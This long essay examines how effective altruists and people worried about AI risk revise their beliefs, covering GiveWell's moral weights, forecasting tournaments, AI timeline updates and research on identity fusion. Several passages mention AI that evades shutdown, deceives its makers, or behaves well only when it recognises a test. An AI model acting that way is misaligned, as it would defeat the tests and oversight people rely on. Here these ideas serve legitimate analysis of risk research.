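Weighing a child's life against other families' spending is a taboo trade-off. GiveWell concedes that it can seem callous, but argues that somebody has to choose because there isn't enough money to prevent every death. Putting the weights in a spreadsheet makes the choice routine. In July 2026, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lowered its standard for global health grants in an announcement that reads like ordinary financial planning. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) puts the new limit at $100 per year of healthy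 life. By the same arithmetic, the old limit was $50.

People in the countries where GiveWell's charities work are often less willing to trade lives against money. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed more than 1,800 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. *Measuring people's preferences* reports that they valued preventing the death of a child under five at about $66,000, nearly five times the median among GiveWell's staff. Respondents commonly argued that no amount of money could justify giving up the chance to save a life. GiveWell then combined the survey with its other research and raised its weight for a child's life from 48 units to 100. Because the weights had to be numbers, people who refused to name a price could influence them only by pushing them up.

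Surveys in 2025 produced similar refusals. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of a Kenyan sample said that no number of extra cash recipients would make them choose a cash programme over one that saved one more child. This looks like a sacred value, but nearly everybody also refused to name a number when the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, even though people buy contraception. Some of these refusals probably came from dislike of the question.

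### Habits for catching mistakes

Effective altruists and rationalists have several habits that they hope will keep them open to correction. They state their credences, so that others can see whether these change. They also publish their mistakes and pay people to criticise them.

GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes in unusual detail how the organisation looked for its own mistakes. About five researchers, most of them new to the programmes, spent two weeks on each of the four top charities looking for ways GiveWell could be wrong. They found that GiveWell had assumed only 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get a mosquito net from another source, a figure from trials about 30 years old. The true share among young children might be 25–50%, which would make the nets 15–30% less cost-effective. GiveWell expected the exercise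 to change between 2% and 12% of that year's grants. All four remained top charities. This could mean that the charities are good or that the reviewers were reluctant to overturn a billion dollars' worth of recommendations, but few organisations publish enough detail for outsiders to raise the question.

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates about AI. One top prize was for moving its probability that advanced AI would cause an existential catastrophe below 3% or above 75%. FTX then went bankrupt, and an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* warned contestants that they would very probably not be paid.

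Open Philanthropy ran its own contest the next year. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries. The winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was, but Schukraft told forum readers that they had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges, who were the funder's own employees, may have been stubborn, or they may have already considered most of the arguments in the best sceptical essays.

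Other advice concerns identity. In his 2009 essay *Keep Your Identity Small*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham argued that people discuss politics and religion badly because they treat their opinions on these subjects as part of who they are. He recommended letting as few things as possible into one's identity. Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) contrasts a soldier, who defends a position, with a scout, who wants an accurate map. Galef advises people to hold labels lightly and to ask how they would judge evidence if it supported the other side.

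Galef also suggests taking pride in being a scout, which goes further than Graham's advice. Someone who is proud of changing their mind has a reason to admit mistakes. But they may also assume they are less biased than other people, and check their own reasoning less.

Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of training works. In forecasting tournaments in the 2010s, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course on probability and common biases. The trained forecasters were roughly a tenth more accurate. But they were predicting world events whose outcomes would soon be known, and most had no cause to defend.

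### The people it attracts

Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, report that the best charities are hundreds of times more effective than typical ones, but that few donors prioritize effectiveness.

Lucius Caviola and other collaborators also found two traits that predict interest in effective altruism. *Expansive altruism* is a willingness to give time or money to help others, including distant strangers. *Effectiveness focus* is a preference for whatever does the most good, even when that means helping one person less to help others more. The two traits were only weakly correlated among Americans, at 0.23, so many people have one without the other. About 14% of Americans in an online sample averaged at least 5 out of 7 on both scales, compared with 81% of effective altruists.

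A high score for effectiveness focus is close to the opposite of a protected value, because it means accepting trade-offs that many people reject. But it does not show that a person is open-minded about facts. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 176 people of similar background. The effective altruists gave away about 16% of their income, against 4% for the comparison group. They also enjoyed hard thinking more and did better on problems where the obvious answer is wrong. But the two groups did not differ significantly on a scale of actively open-minded thinking, which measures whether people believe in changing their minds when evidence goes against them.

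Caviola and his collaborators mention an unfinished study in which people who had pledged to give away part of their income did score higher on that scale, so the question remains open. The scale measures what people believe about changing their minds, which may differ from what they do. Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee less bias, since Stagnaro and colleagues found about as much political bias among numerate people as among others. And a comparison like the one by Law and colleagues cannot show whether the movement teaches people to reason well or attracts people who already do.

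### How the remedy could fail

People could come to treat calculation itself as sacred. Some of the statements that best predicted interest in effective altruism were about duty, such as that it would be wrong to do a little good when one could do much more. People who focused strongly on effectiveness also condemned ineffective donations more harshly. An ineffective donation, such as paying for a guide dog, harms nobody, so their disapproval suggests that they treat effectiveness as a moral rule as well as a method.

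But effective altruists do not treat the numbers as beyond question, whereas people rarely describe a sacred value as provisional or let one another choose a different one. GiveWell calls its own moral weights unsatisfactory and links to a tool that lets donors substitute theirs. Brian Berkey, a University of Pennsylvania philosopher who has written in defence of the movement, gives what he saves by living frugally to GiveDirectly, according to 34th Street Magazine. GiveDirectly hands out cash, the option that came last in the comparison above.

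Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had been involved in the movement since 2015, made a more serious criticism in 2020. Effective altruists prefer to hire and fund people who are "value-aligned", a term that Cremer found in common use but could not find defined. A group that selects for agreement wastes less time arguing but comes to share blind spots. Members welcome small criticisms as proof of open-mindedness, but someone who attacks a basic assumption may seem not to understand it. People who feel out of place then leave or never join, and the group hears fewer objections.

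Cremer was describing her own experience and did not claim to know how common the pattern was. Some members had told her that they kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding, and that fear would also make the pattern hard to measure. Surveys of the movement show unusual agreement on ethics. In 2019, 81% of respondents favoured *consequentialism*, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, compared with about a quarter of professional philosophers. Defenders can reply that any organisation needs people who share its aims, and that such people can still disagree about how to achieve them, as McLean's interviewees did.

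Cost-effectiveness estimates are also a weaker remedy when there is little to measure. GiveWell can correct its figure for mosquito nets because researchers have run trials and can survey households, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction. Suppose a $10 million grant for AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, which is cheaper than saving a life by preventing malaria. If the grant lowers the risk by only one in a billion, each life costs $1.25 million. No available observation can distinguish between these two risk reductions, so the answer depends on judgment, which loyalty to a cause can bias.

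The usual reply is that a donor who ignores AI because the estimates are uncertain is still acting as though the benefit were close to zero, with no better evidence for that. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but not to trust it as much as the estimate for bed nets.

### From a question to an answer

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and AI safety is one answer. An effective altruist who concludes that AI is less dangerous than she thought can move to malaria or animal welfare and remain an effective altruist. Someone who thinks of herself only as an AI safety person would also have to give up that label, so by Graham's reasoning she should find it harder to change her mind.

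Many people have moved from identifying with effective altruism to identifying more narrowly with AI safety. 34th Street Magazine reports that the effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania had emptied by 2024 because its organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Some younger members encountered effective altruism and AI safety together. One student recalled that worksheets at a fellowship for teenagers felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and he later returned to help teach the fellowship. The movement's career-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, has also shifted its focus to AI.

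One can defend the move to AI as effective altruism working properly, since people compared causes, decided that AI mattered most and changed their careers. The movement still funds other causes. Coefficient Giving is expanding its work on AI, but it also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. It is uncertain whether people who switched to AI would switch away again, because they have friends and careers in the field, and the pay can be very good.

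William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, proposes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that the movement widen its work on AI to help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Besides preventing an AI takeover, this would include studying whether AI systems can suffer, how they might manipulate opinion, and whether a small group could use them to seize power. He suggests that about 15% of the movement's members should work mainly outside its traditional causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He rejects the view that effective altruism has done its job and can fade away now that AI safety has its own institutions, as well as the view that it should return to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving.

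The proposal would bring back some of the comparison between causes that the narrower identity leaves out, and MacAskill complains that very few people still look for new causes. But most of the causes it adds assume that AI will transform the world within a few decades, so someone who doubts this would also doubt the case for most of them. MacAskill allows that he could be wrong. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass people within ten years, and he wants a movement that could cope with that. He plans to focus on AI for five years and then reassess, but he expects that most people will not change their plans fast enough as the evidence comes in.

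## How people worried about AI have responded to evidence

Most of the worried people who publish probability estimates about AI are researchers and forecasters. Protesters, who may be more devoted, have left far fewer records of their views.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments.

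*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

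Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
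| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

In odds, the concerned group's median fell by a quarter and the sceptics' median rose by a fifth, so the difference between their shifts is smaller than it seems. The concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics' at the end. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it is doubtful that they moved towards the other side at all.

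Each group could summarise the other's main arguments fairly well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's best arguments left out the first one on that group's list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

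The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

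Part of the reason people change their minds so little is arithmetic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will push it above 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates would then already be higher than 0.1%. Confident people must expect most evidence to change their minds very little, even if they would respond properly to a surprise.

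The two groups were much closer on longer horizons. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute is about timing, since the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

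### What the lack of agreement shows

The concerned group's small shift is not clear evidence of devotion, because the sceptics also shifted little, and most of them were superforecasters with no movement to leave and no career in AI safety to protect. Two groups could also keep disagreeing without any bias if both had already considered the main arguments, because an argument they already know is not new evidence.

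Another reader of the institute's summary thought the two sides' motives were unequal, because AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair reason to check the concerned group's reasoning more carefully. But a superforecaster's reputation depends on good judgment and could suffer if they admitted to having dismissed a serious danger. The concerned group also had a strong reason to hope they were wrong.

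Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought first of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. One of the institute's readers suggested checking whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts them only about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there are no precedents.

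One highly informative crux for each group was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a change of mind among trusted colleagues as a sign that something important had happened. That is sensible, and it is the opposite of the resistance to social pressure that researchers look for in devoted people, although it concerns a belief rather than a value.

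Deferring to colleagues about AI risk can lead to errors. If one researcher lowers her estimate of the risk after seeing a reassuring experiment, and nine colleagues lower theirs because she did, an outsider may count ten pieces of evidence where there is one. A community may also keep an estimate that many of its members privately doubt, if each member waits for the others to change theirs first.

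### An evening at Harvard

People new to the subject change their views more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

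People taking the survey chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints. Those figures exaggerate the change, because 61% of people chose the same range both times and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

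| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew more shifted less, which is what we would expect if they were updating well, since they had probably heard most of the arguments before. We would also expect small shifts if their views were entrenched. Two experts changed their answers, and both lowered them. Entrenched believers would be unlikely to do that, but two people is a very small sample.

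The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are not typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave a median of 5%. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and some people may have felt that they ought to agree with him. Confidence rose most among newcomers. Kestin and Soares treat the link between higher confidence and higher estimates as a sign of genuine updating, but a persuasive speaker could have the same effect with weak evidence. A fairer test would be to have an AI optimist speak to a similar audience for an hour and see whether their estimates fell as readily.

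### Revising the date

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, known in the field as *timelines*, give a better record of individuals changing their minds. The best known are by the team that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the work of improving AI during 2027 and soon becomes able to take control from humanity. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been forecasting in this style for years, and in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* he evaluates an essay he wrote in 2021.

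Eli Lifland, another author, says in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland expected things to take longer. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
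|---|---|---|
| While working on *AI 2027* | About 2027 | 2030 (for a slightly harder milestone) |
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. Others were also disappointed by the pace in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that AI had improved somewhat faster than its historical rate but had not made the very fast progress he had thought plausible. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the two men's dates forward by about a year and a half, because coding systems had improved faster than the team expected.

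In the more dramatic November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The change rests heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The team published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

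The team also grades its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Other ways of averaging would have given 75% or 84%, but they led with the less flattering figure. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, though it had dropped some older predictions from the comparison. It admitted that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that its biggest numerical error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI. It also acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen assumptions that confirmed their existing views.

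Deferring to people in his own circle made Kokotajlo less alarmed in his August forecast. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the speed-up programmers got from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. He used a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

It is hard to say which way wishful thinking would push these forecasters. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone should welcome slow progress, but fast progress would vindicate the forecast in *AI 2027*. The same news can therefore be both good and bad for them, so comparing their responses to good and bad news does not help here.

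Some sceptics have also declined to treat convenient news as support for their view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will spread through society gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had moved towards their thesis because of the disappointment might have misunderstood it. This was honest, but if a disappointing model does not support the thesis, an impressive one may not count much against it either. Its supporters would need to name other evidence that could.

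### Who predicted AI progress best

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. On four AI tests, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal-level performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

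The experts and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply expect rapid progress in their own fields, which happened in AI but not in carbon capture.

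Forecasters did well on some AI questions about 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent in one survey expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and it scored 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

In 2026 progress outran many more forecasts. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. At the time, AI could do this on tasks of about five hours. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, so this one result was weaker evidence than it looked.

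In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, compared how well different groups had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

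Todd took part in the contest he was grading, but he is hard on himself, and the institute's scoring of other questions matches his assessment of superforecasters. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on total output or employment. That result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the test scores do.

AI optimists and people in AI safety often agree that progress will be fast. A record of correctly predicting its speed therefore favours both groups over people who expected little from AI, but does not help decide between the two.

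### From speed to danger

The institute found no significant correlation between how accurate people's short-term forecasts were and how much long-term risk they expected. A possible reason comes from the adversarial collaboration, where both sides expected very capable AI by 2100 and disagreed almost entirely about what it would do. Dividing each group's final probability of catastrophe by its probability that such AI will exist gives a rough risk of 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Bringing the date forward from 2032 to 2028 leaves less time to prepare, but is not evidence that AI will escape control.

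A forecaster could therefore revise their timeline every quarter without ever reconsidering how dangerous AI is. Whether they would reconsider is best judged by how they respond to news about the danger itself, especially good news.

Six of the 11 concerned participants in 2023 lowered their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. They could clearly respond to good news. The study ended before the Trump administration rescinded the American rules on AI, which should have made an even-handed forecaster more worried.

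One *AI 2027* author, quoted in Second Thoughts, has also acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". This is a minor concession, because the argument for extinction risk from AI does not depend on propaganda.

Good news about how AI models behave would be more relevant, but there is very little evidence of how worried people respond to it. The closest evidence comes from the Harvard talk, where Kestin asked whether today's language models might be easier to align than earlier designs because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better. He and Soares suggest that this point may have mattered more to the experts, which could explain why the only two who changed their answers lowered them. Hubinger, who considers current models low-risk but still fears extinction, seems to accept the reassuring evidence about today's systems without applying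 much of it to later ones.

Discounting good behaviour can be reasonable, because a dangerous model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a safety test 90% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time. Someone who gives a 20% chance that a model is dangerous should raise that estimate to 71% if the model fails but lower it only to 18.5% if it passes. But passes should add up, and ten independent ones should bring the estimate down to about 9%. If a model could fool all ten tests in the same way, they are not independent and should count for less. A worried person who discounts good behaviour for this reason should be able to describe a test that the model could not fool that way.

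The METR crux is a commitment of roughly this kind. The concerned participants expected to worry less if nobody had found AI with those dangerous abilities by 2030, and the sceptics expected to worry more if somebody had. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded how much each person expected their view to change, so they can ask the same 22 people again and compare that with the actual change.

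## What it costs to stop believing

An *exit cost* is what a person loses in income, friends, standing or sense of self by leaving a cause. It can affect beliefs long before anybody leaves, because someone who would lose a lot by changing her mind has a reason not to look closely at the case for doing so. For example, a researcher worried about AI risk can name the test result that would reassure her and still have reasons not to check the result.

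Suppose Grace works for an AI safety charity and is deciding whether to spend a month studying the best arguments that the danger is small. She thinks there is a 10% chance that they would convince her. If they did, she would feel obliged to leave, and would lose her job, most of her friends and her sense of purpose. She would pay $300,000 to keep these things, so the expected cost of reading the arguments is $30,000. Leaving would also give her the chance to do more useful work, but most of the benefit would go to strangers. If she cares enough about them, she will read the arguments anyway. Otherwise she may convince herself that she is too busy to read them.

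Grace may apply Bayes' rule correctly to everything she reads but read too little. Comparing her responses to good and bad news would not reveal this mistake. Asking which critics she has read and how long she put off reading them would be more useful.

### How people leave

In *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, drew on interviews with 185 people who had given up an important role, including former doctors, police officers, convicts and nuns. She found that people typically became disillusioned, looked for other roles, reached a turning point that made them decide to leave, and then built an identity as an "ex".

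If people look for another life before they decide to leave, what they would lose by leaving probably matters most while they are looking. Someone with doubts and nowhere to go may get no further than doubting. Ebaugh's interviews cannot show how often this happens, because she spoke to people who had left. The last stage can create a new problem, since a person who becomes known as a former believer has a new identity to protect.

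Former friends can make leaving worse. People tend to judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than a similar outsider, which social psychologists call the *black sheep effect*. A vegan who starts eating meat may get a colder reception from vegan friends than a neighbour who has always eaten it. The friends never expected the neighbour to follow the rule, but seeing another vegan give it up makes it look optional.

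### Whether fusion can weaken

Swann and colleagues originally called fusion irrevocable because renouncing the group seemed dangerously close to renouncing oneself. A fused person who left would also have to rebuild relationships and reconsider the meaning of anything extreme they had done for the group. Swann and colleagues dropped the claim partly because of studies of Spaniards whose country had disappointed them.

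Vázquez, Gómez and Swann (2017), in *Do historic threats to the group diminish identity fusion and its correlates?*, measured people's fusion with Spain before and after three events. The first was a corruption scandal involving the king's daughter and her husband. A month after 126 students completed the fusion scale, some read and wrote about the scandal and the rest did not. Among students whose initial fusion was one standard deviation above average, those who thought about the scandal scored about half a point lower on the 0-to-6 scale. Students with average or low fusion hardly reacted.

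The second study, with 95 students, found that fusion dropped by about 0.7 points after a reminder that Catalonia planned a referendum on independence. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 441 Spaniards to answer just before or just after separatists won the most votes in the 2015 Catalan election. This was a better test because it did not depend on people reading an article. Fusion was again lower after the election among people who had started out strongly fused.

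People's attachment to Spain as a whole weakened, but their feelings about other Spaniards did not. Their willingness to fight and die for the country did not fall in any of the studies, and they were no more eager to change nationality in the two studies that measured this. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that strongly fused people remain committed even when their feeling of oneness weakens.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. In the first two studies, willingness to fight and die averaged only 0.7 and 0.8 out of 6, so it had little room to fall. The "strongly fused" students had scored around 3, the midpoint of the fusion scale. The studies show that moderately patriotic people can become less attached to their country, but they provide little evidence about people who have built their lives around a cause.

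Gómez, Vázquez and colleagues (2019), in *Why people abandon groups*, tried to lower fusion in experiments. They randomly assigned 370 Spaniards to describe two things their country had done that made them question their tie to it, two upsetting encounters with other Spaniards, or their last two journeys to work or university. Participants then completed the fusion scale based on how they felt either "right now" (*state* fusion) or in general (*trait* fusion). Either kind of bad memory lowered state fusion from 2.74 to about 1.8, but trait fusion did not change. In later experiments, people whose fusion fell were also less willing to act for the group.

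The drop in state fusion could reflect a passing mood. A campaigner who comes home from a bad meeting and says she is finished with the movement may feel differently a few days later.

### Reduction, removal and replacement

Swann and colleagues suggest three ways to bring about *defusion*, the weakening or reversal of fusion, and admit that they are speculating.

*Reduction* weakens a person's ties to the group, often through betrayal. Mosab Hassan Yousef left Hamas after he saw its leaders hurting their own people. Attempts by outsiders are risky, because in one study, messages attacking an extremist group increased support for it among the people most at risk of joining. Someone who hopes to talk a friend out of a cause may do better to ask about the friend's own disappointments with it than to send hostile articles.

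*Removal* separates the person from the group. After the Sri Lankan government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, former fighters who stayed in touch with one another held more extreme views than those who did not, though people with extreme views may also be more likely to stay in touch. Prison has had mixed effects, and solitary confinement might strengthen fusion with an idea by giving the prisoner time to think about it.

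*Replacement* gives the person something else to belong to. Yousef joined a Christian Bible group, and many former terrorists started families. Swann and colleagues think this is the most attractive method because the person keeps a source of support, though it is hard to persuade anyone to swap one way of life for another.

Research on crime suggests the same. *Fusing concept to theory* (2025) starts from the finding that many people stop offending after a turning point such as a good job, a strong marriage or a move to a new neighbourhood. It proposes that these changes last best when the person fuses with the new role. Its main practical example is the Twinning Project, which pairs British prisons with football clubs that run courses in coaching and refereeing. Prisoners who took part behaved better, but no one has yet shown that fusion with the club was the reason. The paper also suggests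 that shunning offenders can bind them more tightly to one another, because they share the experience of being excluded.

Swann and colleagues expect these methods to work less well on fusion with an idea than on fusion with a group. People cannot move away from an idea or be betrayed by one, although they can be disappointed when it fails in practice. By this reasoning, someone fused with the aim of preventing an AI catastrophe could leave every organisation in the field and remain as devoted as before. But AI safety, unlike an ideal such as freedom, also involves predictions, some with dates, so its followers can be disappointed when those predictions fail.

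### Sceptics who stayed welcome

AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose became two of the best-known critics of pessimism about alignment. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* quotes Pope as one of a group who "do not think we are doomed from AI" and want to bring that view to the public. He criticizes the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI departs from human values as it suddenly becomes much more capable across many fields. Pope argues that human evolution is no evidence for this scenario, though people who fear it often point to how quickly humans outgrew the evolutionary pressures that shaped them.

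In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, gave him a $50,000 first prize for the essay that made this argument. One of its second prizes, worth $37,500, went to an essay arguing that AI is very unlikely, by default, to deceive its makers about its aims. Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, whose results the funder considered the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. Prizes like these reduce the financial cost of dissent, but they are one-off payments, and most people live on a salary.

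Belrose has written of an "Optimist community" to which she and Pope belong. The community makes doubt easier, since people who stop believing in doom have another group to join. It could also become a replacement in Swann's sense, leaving its members as attached to optimism as others are to the belief in doom. Pope and Belrose could keep doing technical research on AI whatever they concluded about the risk, so their experience is a mild test of what people lose by dissenting.

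Jaime Sevilla more clearly changed his mind. He helped found Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and has said that he became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He did not have to give up his organisation to say so. He has also pointed out that explaining every change of view in public takes a lot of time, which is a small but real burden.

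People seem to lose very little when they revise their beliefs less dramatically. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* gives several reasons why its author, who works in AI safety, had become more hopeful. The field had grown from perhaps 20 full-time researchers in 2018 to several hundred, governments might slow AI down, and improvised safety methods might work on powerful systems. The author had also become more worried that people would misuse AI.

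People also change their minds in the other direction. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes going from excitement about AI to extreme concern. On each topic, he sets out what he used to believe, then explains why he stopped believing it. Readers can check an account like that more easily than a bare announcement of a new view.

### The founders of Mechanize

The response was much angrier when sceptics acted on their views. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, another founder of Epoch AI, launched Mechanize with his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The company's stated aim was "the full automation of the economy", and it measured its potential market by the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied to Besiroglu, "How could you?" and called him "a traitor".

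People usually call an opponent a traitor only if they thought he was on their side. Elmore also campaigns against OpenAI, but its executives never seemed to be her allies. This looks like the black sheep effect, although one angry reply isn't enough to establish it. Critics also had a complaint that did not depend on loyalty. Funders worried about AI had supported Epoch, and these critics thought the company's founders were using knowledge and reputations gained there to speed AI up. Barnett denied diverting any charitable money and said the company did not plan to make significant use of his earlier work.

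The sequence of events suggests that people objected to the company rather than to Barnett's opinions. He had argued against the usual case for AI risk for some time, and at the end of 2024 a member of the effective altruism forum named him one of its best contributors of the year and praised the quality of his unorthodox posts. After the launch, some members still defended the founders for acting consistently with beliefs they had never hidden. Others concluded that safety organisations should hire people who share their values, and were asked how a forecasting group could forecast well if it hired only people who already agreed.

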